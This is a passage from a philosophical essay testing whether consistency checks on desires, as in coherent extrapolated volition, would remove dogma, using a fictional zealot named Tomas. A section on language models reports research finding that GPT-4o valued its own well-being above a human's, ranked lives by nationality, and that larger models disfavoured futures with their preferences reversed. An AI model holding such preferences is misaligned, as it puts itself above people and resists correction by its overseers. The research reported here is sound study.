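Street developed this view in a paper defending an odder character invented by Derek Parfit. This man cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), discusses a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight. He wakes on Tuesday, faces an agonising operation and bitterly regrets having scheduled it. As Street points out, the man on Monday and the man on Tuesday then have directly opposed aims.

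An eccentric who looks coherent on any one day may not be coherent over a lifetime. The same could be true of a zealot who would regret at seventy what he did at twenty. Extrapolation can use this inconsistency, but only if he would in fact come to regret it. It may find no such inconsistency in Tomas, who has wanted heretics punished for decades and has never regretted it.

### Smith's claim that rational people would converge

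In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith claimed that fully rational people would all come to want the same things for any given situation. He argued that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person, on his account, has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. He thought deliberating correctly included looking for general desires that would explain and justify our particular ones, and giving up any that don't fit.

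This would be very good news for CEV. If Smith is right, Caligula and Tomas must both have made a mistake somewhere, even if we can't see where.

Smith argued that when two people disagree about whether there is a reason to help a stranger, they seem to disagree about a single question, and neither would be satisfied to hear that the reason exists for one of them but not the other. He also thought that moral argument had already produced much agreement, for example about slavery. He suggested that where disagreements persist, one side has often taken its views from a religious authority rather than from free discussion.

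The way people talk shows that they expect an answer everyone could accept, but they could be mistaken. Smith accepted that if rational people wouldn't converge, there would be no reasons of the kind he was describing. The agreement about slavery is better evidence, although the people who came to agree already had a lot in common and were also influenced by wars, laws and economic change. Smith's explanation of stubborn disagreement may well be true, but a supporter of the consistency test can't rely on it without assuming that following an authority is a fault in reasoning, which is what the test should establish.

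Making desires more unified doesn't clearly favour decent ones either. Caligula has only one aim, so his desires could hardly be more unified. Tomas could make his desires more unified by caring less about mangoes and his daughter and more about the book. An ordinary person who loves their family, their country and jazz has much less unified desires than Caligula.

In later work, Smith argued that every ideal agent must have certain wants, including a want not to interfere with people's use of their reason. An agent needs its own later self to be able to think clearly, and Smith thought it would be arbitrary for the agent to care about this only for itself. But, as with Nagel's argument, an egoist can accept that everyone has this concern for themselves without caring whether other people can think clearly.

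### Coherent preferences in language models

The ideally coherent Caligula is hypothetical, but researchers have looked for something similar in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They required each model to choose between two outcomes at a time and asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options for half of the trials.

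They then tried to fit the choices with a utility function. Each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which represents how much the model's choices waver. The predicted probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. The prediction is 50% if the averages are equal and about 84% if they differ by the square root in the denominator. A good fit on choices the researchers held back means one ranking explains most of the model's choices.

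The fit improved as models became more capable. In the NeurIPS version of the paper by Mazeika and colleagues, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-back choices for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one about pizza toppings.

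Some of the preferences were objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, much as Tomas would refuse the pill. However, the researchers found no sign that current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force.

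The preferences of more capable models also became more alike. The researchers think the more likely cause is that the models learned from much the same text, although someone might also expect this convergence from Smith's argument. If they're right, the models' agreement is poor evidence of what reason requires.

The exchange rates are less reliable than the rankings. The researchers inferred them by fitting a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of people, and GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked directly. When an online critic reworded the questions to make the choice between the two groups clearer, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the researchers replied that letting models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to equality. That effect of reasoning is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes reflection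 removes bad preferences.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that the preferences were so coherent. A ranking that fits a fixed list of choices can stop fitting when the options change slightly. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. Against the same alternative, a coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, a model fails if it picks the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48% of the time.

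Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed. The measure is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, and most sequences did rise overall. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. With reasoning switched off, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1% and the standard GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's.

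Religion was one of the least coherent topics. With reasoning on, models averaged 43% on it, compared with 89% on the preservation of life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text.

Even a stable ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the original kind of experiment with seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. A sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won, and the researchers varied whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low.

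Independent AI judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to make an effort produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time, so they could do better work when they had a reason to. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent set of choices doesn't show that a model is motivated by what it chooses. If so, GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities is a poor model of a fanatic, whose ideal motivates him enough that he will go to prison for it.

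All these experiments test whether choices fit a ranking, as Tomas's did from the start, not whether the reasoning behind those choices is consistent. They do illustrate that a ranking can become more orderly without becoming more acceptable.

An AI that ran the consistency test on people might also introduce contradictions of its own. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, for instance by estimating how much the person would pay. They found large and persistent inconsistencies in the models' judgments that no single utility function could reproduce. If an AI's picture of Tomas had the same fault, some of the contradictions it found in his wants would come from the AI.

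## Choosing what to give up when wants conflict

Tomas obeys his own holy book but would refuse to obey Irena's, and step 5 of the consistency test resolves this inconsistency by removing his obedience. He could also resolve it by continuing to obey his book and giving hers some weight too. The two books' commands would be hard to reconcile at midwinter, but he would only have to give each command some weight. So even when the test correctly identifies an inconsistency, it doesn't follow that the obedience should go.

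A repair is a change to a set of wants that removes an inconsistency. Under the reflective equilibrium of Goodman and Rawls, a person may revise either a general principle or a particular want that conflicts with it. Even if people ought to repair their inconsistencies, which is a separate question, supporters of the test need a rule for choosing between the possible repairs.

### Three small cases

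Tomas is writing his will and can leave his savings to his temple, his daughter or the local hospital. He prefers the temple to his daughter because his holy book commands it. He prefers his daughter to the hospital because he loves her, and the hospital to the temple because the sick need the money more. These preferences form a cycle, and he can break it by reversing any one of them.

| Preference he reverses | New ranking, best first |
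|---|---|
| Temple over daughter | Daughter, hospital, temple |
| Daughter over hospital | Hospital, temple, daughter |
| Hospital over temple | Temple, daughter, hospital |

Each repair changes a single preference, and each sends the money somewhere different.

The number of repairs grows quickly with the number of conflicts. If Tomas has ten pairs of wants, and the two wants in each pair conflict only with each other, he can repair each pair by dropping either one. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 repairs, and twenty pairs would give more than a million. Every repair drops exactly one want from each pair, so counting the losses doesn't help him choose.

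In the third case, counting does give an answer, but a bad one. Tomas pities people who suffer for their beliefs and wants nobody in his town to suffer that way. He also wants the authorities to do five things his book commands: fine heretics, bar them from the hospital, banish them, imprison them and take away their children. These five wants are consistent with each other, but each conflicts with the compassionate one. He can restore consistency by dropping either the five or the one, so a rule that prefers the fewest deletions drops the compassionate want.

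This result also depends on how someone counts the wants, even though Tomas feels the same under every count. If the five commands count as one want, to treat heretics as the book requires, the two sides tie. If Tomas's pity counts as ten wants, one for each heretic in town, dropping the five commands is the smaller change, so the pity stays.

### Giving up as little as possible

Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on the same problem for beliefs since the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the dominant theory, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. To give up a belief, a person must also give up enough other beliefs that it no longer follows from the rest. A "remainder" is a set of beliefs left after doing this without removing anything unnecessarily. There are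 usually several remainders, so a "selection function" picks the best ones, and the person keeps the beliefs those have in common.

Treated this way, Tomas's third case has two remainders, one with only his pity and the other with the five commands. Neither removes anything unnecessarily, because putting back any want would restore the conflict. By this standard of minimal loss, keeping five wants is no better than keeping one. The choice between them depends on the selection function, and logic doesn't determine which selection function to use.

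Tomas would lose all six wants if an AI selected every remainder, though that might look neutral, because the pity and the commands have nothing in common. In the case of the ten pairs, he would lose all twenty. An AI could be cautious but less destructive by leaving his wants in place and acting only where every repair agrees. This is close to Yudkowsky's remark about leaving the choice alone where a person could settle in several places. The AI would then let Tomas write his own will, which seems sensible, but the test would not have removed any dogma.

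Giving up as little as possible can leave traces of what a person gave up. One AGM rule requires someone who drops a belief and later regains it to recover every belief they lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had children. When a reliable source tells him that she did have a child, the rule requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. In effect, he had still believed that if she had any children, she had one of each.

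Similarly, a former believer who gave to the poor only because his book commanded it might stop giving, then later come to care about poor people for their own sake. A repair that preserved as much as possible might also bring back the book's view of which poor people deserve help.

A more basic problem with the fewest-changes rule is that it often produces a tie. In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan apply belief revision to preferences. They give the example of Alice, who likes apples best, then pears, oranges and bananas. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and now prefers bananas to apples. She must drop her old preference for apples over bananas, and enough others that it no longer follows by transitivity.

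Alice can do this in two equally small ways. If she stops preferring pears and oranges to bananas, her new ranking is bananas, apples, pears, oranges. If she stops preferring apples to pears and oranges, it is pears, oranges, bananas, apples. Her favourite fruit therefore depends on which preferences she gives up. The algorithm that Alechina and colleagues propose always chooses the first kind of repair, which simplifies the computation but doesn't give Alice a reason to prefer that repair.

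niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, draws each option as a point and each preference as an arrow, then counts how many arrows someone would have to add or remove to produce a complete ranking. In one example there are three options, a, b and c, and the only preference is for a over b. There are three equally cheap repairs, because c can go at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. An example with seven options and a cycle has 49.

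*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, a longer study by the same writer, examined every possible arrangement of arrows for up to five options. There are more than 33 million arrangements for five options alone.

| Options | Share with a single cheapest repair | Average number of cheapest repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.1% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16.4% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.4 |

Nobody's preferences are a random arrangement of arrows, so these figures don't show how often a real person's preferences would have only one repair. But they count against the hope that the right repair will become obvious once an AI knows enough of a person's preferences.

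The study also tested HodgeRank, which gives each option a score so that the gaps between scores fit the preferences as closely as possible. HodgeRank always gives one answer if ties are allowed. For Tomas's will, the answer is a three-way tie, although he has a definite view about every pair.

Both methods can also change preferences that were already consistent. Someone might rank fruit consistently and dairy products consistently but be inconsistent about food as a whole. A good repair would presumably leave the ranking of fruit alone. In a sample of arrangements with ten options, HodgeRank preserved all such consistent parts only 33% of the time. In a summary of the research, niplav (2023) judges the two methods by seven criteria and reports that two of the criteria are incompatible, so no method could satisfy all seven.

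### Strength, connections and personal choice

Another possible rule is to keep the strongest want. If Tomas's pity has a strength of 8 and each of the five commands has a strength of 2, his pity outweighs any one command but not all five together, which total 10. Supporters of the rule would have to decide whether to compare wants one at a time or add them up. Either way, whether dogma survives depends on the believer. Someone who obeys reluctantly would lose his commanded wants, while Hare's fanatic would keep all of his. Strength also changes from day to day. Tomas may feel the most pity just after visiting a prison and the least just after a sermon.

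Research on belief revision suggests a different rule. Gärdenfors proposed that people should be slowest to give up their most "entrenched" beliefs, those most useful for inquiry and deliberation. A scientist who must choose between a law of nature and a single observation should generally keep the law, because it explains much more. The equivalent for wants would be to keep whichever want supports the most others.

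This rule would protect dogma. Tomas's obedience determines what he eats, when he rests, whom he hopes his daughter will marry and how he expects to be buried, while his pity leads to a few visits and donations. The more completely a religion or ideology organises someone's life, the safer it would be, and a harmless liking for jazz would lose almost any conflict. The comparison with beliefs also fails, because the thousands of observations a law explains are evidence for it, whereas a want that gives rise to thousands of others may have nothing in its favour except that Tomas has it.

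The obvious alternative is to let Tomas choose. This is the most respectful rule, and it can settle ties that counting can't. But Tomas may look in the book to decide which want to give up, and he will probably find a passage telling him to put obedience first. An AI could instead predict what a better-informed Tomas would choose, but it might first have to settle some of his conflicts to work out what that Tomas would be like.

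His answer may also depend on when and how someone asks. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how someone presents the issue.

None of these rules reliably keeps the pity and removes the punishments. Supporters could adopt whichever rule gives that result for Tomas, but then they would be choosing it because they themselves disapprove of punishing heretics.

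### Preferences about preferences

The smoker's wish not to want cigarettes is a meta-preference, a preference about his own preferences. A commenter on niplav's draft suggested using meta-preferences to choose between repairs, for instance by treating removing a preference as 1.5 times as bad as adding one. A weight could also protect Tomas's pity, but only if dropping the pity counted as worse than dropping all five commands together.

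Stuart Armstrong makes the stronger claim that meta-preferences determine what counts as an inconsistency. His favourite film depends on his mood, so if he had to name one, his answers on different days would contradict each other. He would like more control over his mood changes and might remove some of the worst, but he wants to keep the rest simply because he prefers to be like that. His changing taste in films is therefore not an error to correct.

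The same behaviour can be consistent in one person and inconsistent in another. A woman who lives in one town, works in a second and spends her weekends in a third pays for transport every week and ends up where she started. She is living as she wants to, although she looks like the victim of a money pump. An observer can't tell whether someone is repeating a cycle by mistake without knowing what that person would change about themselves.

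Armstrong's other example is someone who wants a certain amount of company each week, and so wants to see people on some days and avoid them on others. An AI could treat this in three ways:

- It could call the want an error, and either delete it or replace it with a simple wish for company or for solitude.
- It could accept it as it stands, since there is nothing contradictory about wanting a weekly average.
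- It could decide that the person really wants to feel connected to others, and that company is only a means to that feeling.

Each approach goes wrong if the AI applies it to every conflicting want. If the AI called them all errors, people would have almost no wants left. If it accepted them all, it would treat every passing mood as a deep value. If it looked for a simpler want behind each one, it might replace someone's friends with a drug that makes that person feel connected. Armstrong thinks we can't use consistency to decide which approach is right, because we can only call a want inconsistent after deciding which of the person's wants are true.

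This explains a lot about ordinary tastes, but it can also preserve dogma in another way. Tomas is ashamed of his pity and wishes he were a more obedient man. If we use his meta-preferences to identify errors, his compassion counts as one. Yudkowsky's Fred had a meta-preference against hatred, so correcting him by his own standards saved Steve's life. The same procedure applied to Tomas would make him crueller. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck helps Jim escape from slavery and believes he is doing wrong. An extrapolation that gave Huck's standards priority over his sympathies would have sent Jim back.

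Franklin and colleagues warn against giving meta-preferences automatic priority, and say that a weak one shouldn't override a strong ordinary preference. That rule might preserve Huck's sympathy, but it wouldn't preserve the sympathy of someone whose shame was stronger.

They also point out that the usual conditions for idealising someone's preferences, such as full information, calm reflection and enough time, are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel most themselves when they are angry or in love, and might not want an AI to consult the calm version of them. Franklin and colleagues treat even the desire to be consistent as a preference, one level above the others, about how to settle conflicts between them. If so, anyone who applies a consistency test is partly assuming that the person being tested already wants to be consistent.

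### When the order of arguments matters

The order in which Tomas considers his conflicts can change the result, even if he makes every decision the same way. Say he would choose pity over the commands to imprison heretics, banish them, bar them from the hospital and take away their children, but would choose the command to fine them over pity. If he considers the fines first, he drops his pity. Nothing he wants then conflicts with the other four commands, so he keeps all five. If he considers the fines last, he first drops the four harsher commands because of his pity, then drops his pity because of the fines. He ends up wanting only to fine heretics.

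A commenter named Marcello raised a more general version of this problem in 2008, in response to Yudkowsky's essays on ethics. Small accidents, such as a person's mood when they first hear an argument, could influence which arguments they come to trust, and that could influence how they judge later ones. Two extrapolations of the same person might then produce very different preferences, with no mistake in either.

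Knowing more doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because nobody can learn everything at once, and different sets of true stories can change what a person wants in different ways. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), one commenter suggested that she might care more about other people after a hundred heartwarming stories, but less after a hundred stories of people treating each other badly.

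Defenders of extrapolation have an appealing reply to Marcello. Most people wouldn't want their values to depend on the order in which they heard arguments. If they learned about this effect, they would keep thinking until their values no longer depended on the order.

Experiments on philosophers suggest that choosing what to give up is harder than it sounds. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented pairs of moral dilemmas to more than 300 professional philosophers, other academics, and members of the public. One pair compared pushing someone in front of a runaway trolley with switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one person. Participants who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order effects were about as large for the philosophers as for everyone else.

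The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This matters particularly for extrapolation, because someone who settles on a principle will apply it to other cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who were familiar with the trolley problem, who said they had held a stable opinion before the study, or who claimed expertise on the issue.

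A short delay in an online study is very different from the years of thought that extrapolation allows, and knowing about a bias in general is different from seeing how it changed your own answer. An AI could also show simulated people the same arguments in many orders and look for conclusions that always appear. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, so it would probably have to take a sample. This would measure what Yudkowsky calls spread. But where the conclusions differed, the AI would still need a way to choose among them, or would have to leave the matter alone.

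Some defenders think that choosing at random would be good enough. If several extrapolations of humanity all lead to worlds that people would love, it may not matter much which one they get. This is reasonable as long as all the likely results are good. But if one order of arguments led Tomas's town to fine heretics and another led it to imprison them, a random choice would not be good enough for the heretics.

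Armstrong's story *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to Death* is about a series of changes to a man's values that goes wrong even though each step seems acceptable. The man, also called Armstrong, wants to become more altruistic, so he extends his concern to all sentient creatures. Because the boundary around sentience is blurry, he goes on to include all living things, and eventually objects of every kind. The seventh version of him dislikes the destruction of anything and is in turmoil.

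Readers of the story disagreed about where he went wrong. One thought the first step was the mistake, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anybody's values. Another thought only the last step was clearly wrong. In a comment, Yudkowsky imagined showing the story to an AI as an example of what CEV should not do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and give a general rule against it. A reader continued the dialogue by having the human admit he isn't smart enough to answer and ask to be made smarter, after which he has to give a rule for which improvements are safe.

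A simple safeguard would let the original person reject any step that leads somewhere he finds objectionable. But a committed racist would then reject every path away from racism, and a devout believer would reject every path away from his religion. The reader who discussed this safeguard suggested limiting extrapolation to two or three steps at a time as a compromise. This would prevent the worst surprises, but someone who needed five steps to stop wanting heretics punished would still want them punished after the first round.

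That a conclusion would shock the original person is poor evidence against it. Another reader imagined an eighteenth-century man who refuses to grant rights to black people because the same argument would lead to rights for women. He is right about where the argument leads, but his horror at the conclusion needs correcting.

Armstrong suggested looking at how many different positions the process can end in. If ten trillion moral starting points lead to only a thousand final positions, he thought, the result depends more on the process than on the values people started with, and the process is flawed. A reader replied that a good process might well have far fewer satisfactory endpoints than starting points. Children begin with many wrong ideas about arithmetic and mostly end up with the same right ones. So we can't judge a process by its number of endpoints unless we have an independent reason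 to trust its steps. We have such a reason for arithmetic but not for resolving conflicts between wants, where we have only competing rules for what to give up.

### Wants that only look inconsistent

A test that looks for inconsistencies may find too many. Suppose a woman would lie to a debt collector to protect her brother but not a stranger. She would also drive all night to help an old friend, but not a better person she has never met. If her rule is "lie when it protects someone" or "help the people who most deserve it", she breaks it constantly. A strict test would remove her loyalty, and probably her love for her friend too.

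Many other wants depend on context. People want food when they are hungry but not right after lunch, and they want jokes at a party but not at a funeral. If the test did not account for context, it could delete nearly everything a person cares about.

One natural reply is that these wants are consistent when described more precisely. The woman wants to protect her own brother, and she thinks other people should protect theirs. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who takes an apple from a full bowl but won't take the last one, only because that would be rude. He prefers an apple to nothing in the first case and nothing to an apple in the second. niplav notes that arrows between options can't represent a preference that changes with which options are available. A computer using this method would therefore need the more precise description before it started.

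Unfortunately, a precise enough description of the outcomes can remove any conflict. Tomas could say that leaving his savings to the temple instead of his daughter is a different outcome from leaving them to the temple instead of the hospital. His cycle then disappears, because no outcome appears in it twice. Anyone else could do the same, so nobody would ever have inconsistent preferences.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Rudeness is such a difference, so the guest is consistent. Tomas's two ways of giving to the temple probably don't differ in this way, unless he can explain why the rejected alternative matters. Broome's limit seems right, but applying it means deciding which differences are worth caring about, so a test that relies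 on it no longer checks only for consistency.

The same reply can defend dogma as well as loyalty, up to a point. Tomas used it against Irena when he appealed to his own people's book. It let him keep his diet but not the taboo or the punishments.

Tomas could try to recover those wants with an even narrower rule, such as that everyone should obey any book that a particular prophet received on a particular mountain. Only one book fits, so he accepts the rule in every case. The earlier restriction, that he must count any difference he names in other cases too, has no other cases to apply to. The AI could ask about an imaginary second book from the same mountain, but Tomas could agree to obey that one as well.

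Love often depends on a description that fits only one thing. A woman who loves her husband wouldn't transfer her love to a stranger with the same charm and a better temper. She may mention the years they have spent together, but she wouldn't leave him for an exact copy who remembered those years too. A rule against such descriptions that is strict enough to disqualify Tomas's attachment to his book after forty years might also disqualify her love for her husband, while a rule that permits them would allow both. Under Broome's limit, somebody would have to decide whether coming from that mountain makes it rational for everyone to obey a book, which is what Tomas and Irena disagree about.

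## Whether consistency may overrule a want

If everyone agreed which differences between holy books matter, and which repair is best when someone's wants conflict, an AI could tell Tomas exactly which want to give up. But he could still ask why he should. He has lived with the inconsistency for decades, and he may care far more about his book than about treating similar cases alike.

### Testing the test

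Supporters of the consistency test ask Tomas why he wants what he wants, so he can fairly ask why they demand consistency. Suppose Vera, who supports the test, has to answer him.

She could say that she simply wants to be consistent. This is a final want, and it passes on the own-want reading, but Tomas needn't share it any more than he shares her taste in fruit. She could say that reason requires consistency and add nothing further. Her last answer would have the same form as "Because it is the book", and the own-want reading would remove it. Or she could say that nobody can think or act without being consistent, so Tomas already relies on consistency, even when he argues with her.

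On the all-instances reading, Vera's demand probably passes, since she would apply it to herself too. But in step 4, accepting a reason only means giving it some weight wherever it applies. Tomas can agree that inconsistency counts against his obedience and decide that his love of the book counts for more. Step 5 doesn't let him do that, because it drops every want that fails. Vera therefore lets consistency overrule everything else, which she allows no other reason to do, and she needs an argument for the exception.

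### Wants and truth

Consistency can overrule a belief. If Tomas believes both that the temple dates from 1740 and that it dates from 1810, at least one of his beliefs is false. But wants aren't true or false. Someone who wants to live by the sea and also wants to live in the mountains will be disappointed about one of them, though neither want is a mistake.

Some people conclude that wants need no justification. On this view, a person either feels a want or doesn't, as with hunger or warmth, so it makes no sense to call it irrational. Forgetting this can do damage, as when someone makes their partner justify every harmless pleasure and then criticises each answer.

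This seems right about ice cream. It is less clear for a smoker, whose urge may include a prediction that the next cigarette will do him good, although he could reply that it will for the next ten minutes. The view also applies only to having a want, so even if nobody can fault Tomas for wanting the authorities to punish heretics, it doesn't follow that an AI should help bring that about.

One argument may give consistency the same authority over morality that it has over beliefs. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao assumes that there are moral truths, whether or not they depend on people's minds. Reality contains no contradictions, so a moral theory that contradicts itself can't be true. Vera would then have a reason for her demand, because consistency, like a good doctor's word, would be evidence about something Tomas may already care about.

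Consistency alone wouldn't help her much, because she can obey one book and ignore another without contradiction. She needs a reason to prefer one general principle to a list of separate rules, and Zhao has an argument for that too. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, each of which might be either wrong or permissible. If a separate duty governs each kind, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If a single feature, such as causing suffering, decides all ten cases, and there are five candidate features, only five combinations are possible. If the actual pattern matches one of those five, and each theory's combinations were equally likely, that pattern had a one in five chance under the single-feature theory and a one in 1,024 chance under the theory of separate duties. The simpler theory is then more likely to be true, unless it was much less plausible to begin with.

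Zhao acknowledges that the result also depends on how confident people are in their particular judgements. If Tomas is certain that heretics deserve punishment, he can keep that judgement and accept a messier theory.

Extrapolation creates another problem for this argument. If "right" refers to what people would want after the idealised changes, then moral facts are facts about those wants, and consistent facts can describe conflicting wants. For example, it could be true that a fully informed Tomas would want both to forgive heretics and to punish them. Yudkowsky said that an extrapolated volition need not be coherent. Zhao thinks that if there are no moral truths, there may be no justification for insisting on simplicity or even, to some degree, on consistency.

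### What nobody can choose

Vera's last answer was that nobody can do without consistency. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith asks why people who believe there are no objective moral truths should still care about ethics. He points out that literal inconsistency isn't an option for anyone. A man can't both buy a suit and not buy it. He also can't always give everyone equal consideration and be especially helpful to his friends, at least as those policies are ordinarily understood. Even if he says he doesn't much care about consistency, he will still end up doing one or the other.

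Defenders of extrapolation similarly say that preferences have to meet some minimal standard of consistency to mean anything. They add that someone who ought to care about a thing also ought to care about what it implies.

Tomas needs this much consistency, but he already has it. Obeying one book and not another is a possible way to live. As Carlsmith notes, people who talk about ethical consistency often mean treating apparently similar cases alike, and someone who fails to do that hasn't attempted anything impossible. Tomas would have a problem only if he also claimed to obey every book that declares itself the only true one. That claim would be false, but he could withdraw it and go on obeying his own book.

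### A taste for consistency

Some people want consistency for its own sake. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who says he is "constructed" to care about resolving any inconsistencies he finds in himself.

Carlsmith doesn't find a liking for consistency satisfying as a reason to do ethics. It is one preference among many, so a person would have to weigh it against the others, whereas philosophers treat consistency as a fixed limit. It also seems weak next to suffering, death and joy. If Vera objected to punishing heretics only because it made Tomas's wants inconsistent, she would have missed most of what is wrong with it.

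Consistency can also lead to conclusions that almost nobody likes. Suppose a utopia has 100 people, each with a welfare of 99. Raising their welfare to 100 and adding a million lizards with a welfare of 1 seems like an improvement, since the people gain and the lizards' lives are just worth living. Then giving all 1,000,100 creatures a welfare of 2 seems like another improvement, since total welfare rises from 1,010,000 to 2,000,200, the average roughly doubles, and everyone is equal. If "better than" is transitive, this final world, made up almost entirely of barely contented lizards, is better than the utopia. Philosophers call this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

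In a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the writer Scott Alexander refused to accept a conclusion just because his principles implied it. Carlsmith reports that Alexander compared such arguments to a mugging by a philosopher. If his principles turned out to imply something terrible, Alexander wrote, "I will just not do that, and switch to some other set of axioms." He was milder in a follow-up, where he admitted that he had been doing philosophy like everyone else. He preferred to leave the subject vague until someone found rules that didn't violate his intuitions so blatantly.

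Carlsmith agrees that no argument can force Alexander to give up the utopia, but he doubts that refusing is as easy as it sounds. Alexander had tried to avoid one terrible conclusion by suggesting that it might be slightly bad to create people whose lives are good but below average. If so, creating enough of them could be worse than creating one person whose life is not worth living, which is also a terrible conclusion.

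If Vera tells Tomas that consistency requires him to stop obeying his book, he can just refuse too. Many readers will sympathise more with Alexander than with Tomas, but mainly because they share Alexander's view of the lizards. Anyone who lets Alexander refuse but not Tomas is relying on a judgement about which conclusions are terrible, and that judgement must come from something other than consistency.

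### Losing money in circles

Money-pump arguments are meant to persuade people who don't care about consistency by appealing to something they do care about. The cycle in Tomas's will shows how. He has £6,000, and his lawyer charges £50 for each new draft.

| Draft | Who inherits | Why he pays for the change | Savings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Temple | | £6,000 |
| Second | Hospital | He prefers the hospital to the temple | £5,950 |
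| Third | Daughter | He prefers his daughter to the hospital | £5,900 |
| Fourth | Temple | He prefers the temple to his daughter | £5,850 |

After three changes, the will is the same as before and Tomas has lost £150. After forty such rounds, nothing would be left to inherit.

Carlsmith used to like this argument but became suspicious of it after talking to people who were willing to accept circular preferences. Someone who knows all the offers in advance can choose one of the three options and stick to it. This works less well if some offers come as a surprise. A person might choose chocolate over vanilla, learn that there is also strawberry, and pay to switch to vanilla. That looks silly, but it may not happen often or cost much. Carlsmith suggests that someone who wanted more money or influence might do better to practise public speaking than to repair their preferences.

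Repairing inconsistent preferences also has a drawback. Tomas wanted every change he paid for. If he stops at the hospital, he goes against his preference for his daughter, and stopping anywhere else goes against another preference. He may care more about each of those preferences than about the lawyer's fees.

On this argument, Tomas would be rewarded for becoming coherent. Carlsmith's deeper objection is that what counts as a reward depends on what Tomas values, which is what he is trying to decide. Carlsmith makes the same complaint about many appeals to CEV, which treat a messy person as if they already had a hidden, consistent set of goals that somebody only had to compute.

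Some arguments for transitivity don't involve losing money. In an example of Carlsmith's, someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. Suppose a coin toss decides which fruit they get. One ticket gives apples on heads and pears on tails, and another gives oranges on heads and grapes on tails. The first ticket is better whichever way the coin lands. But if the second ticket's prizes are swapped, so that it gives grapes on heads and oranges on tails, the second ticket is better whichever way the coin lands. The swap doesn't change the chance of getting any fruit, so someone who cares only about the fruit and the chances would have to prefer each ticket to the other.

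This is much closer to literal inconsistency, and it is a good reason to avoid circular preferences. But it doesn't give Tomas a reason to stop obeying his book, because obeying his own book and not Irena's doesn't form a cycle.

### Preferences with gaps

Defences of expected utility theory often use money pumps. On this theory, a rational person gives every outcome a number and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average. This requires her preferences to be transitive and also complete, meaning that she can compare any two options.

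Many people have gaps in their preferences. A woman offered jobs as a nurse and as a violinist may be unable to say which she prefers, even when she is offered an extra £500 to become a nurse. If she were indifferent, any bonus would make her prefer nursing, so she doesn't rank the jobs as equal but has no ranking of them at all.

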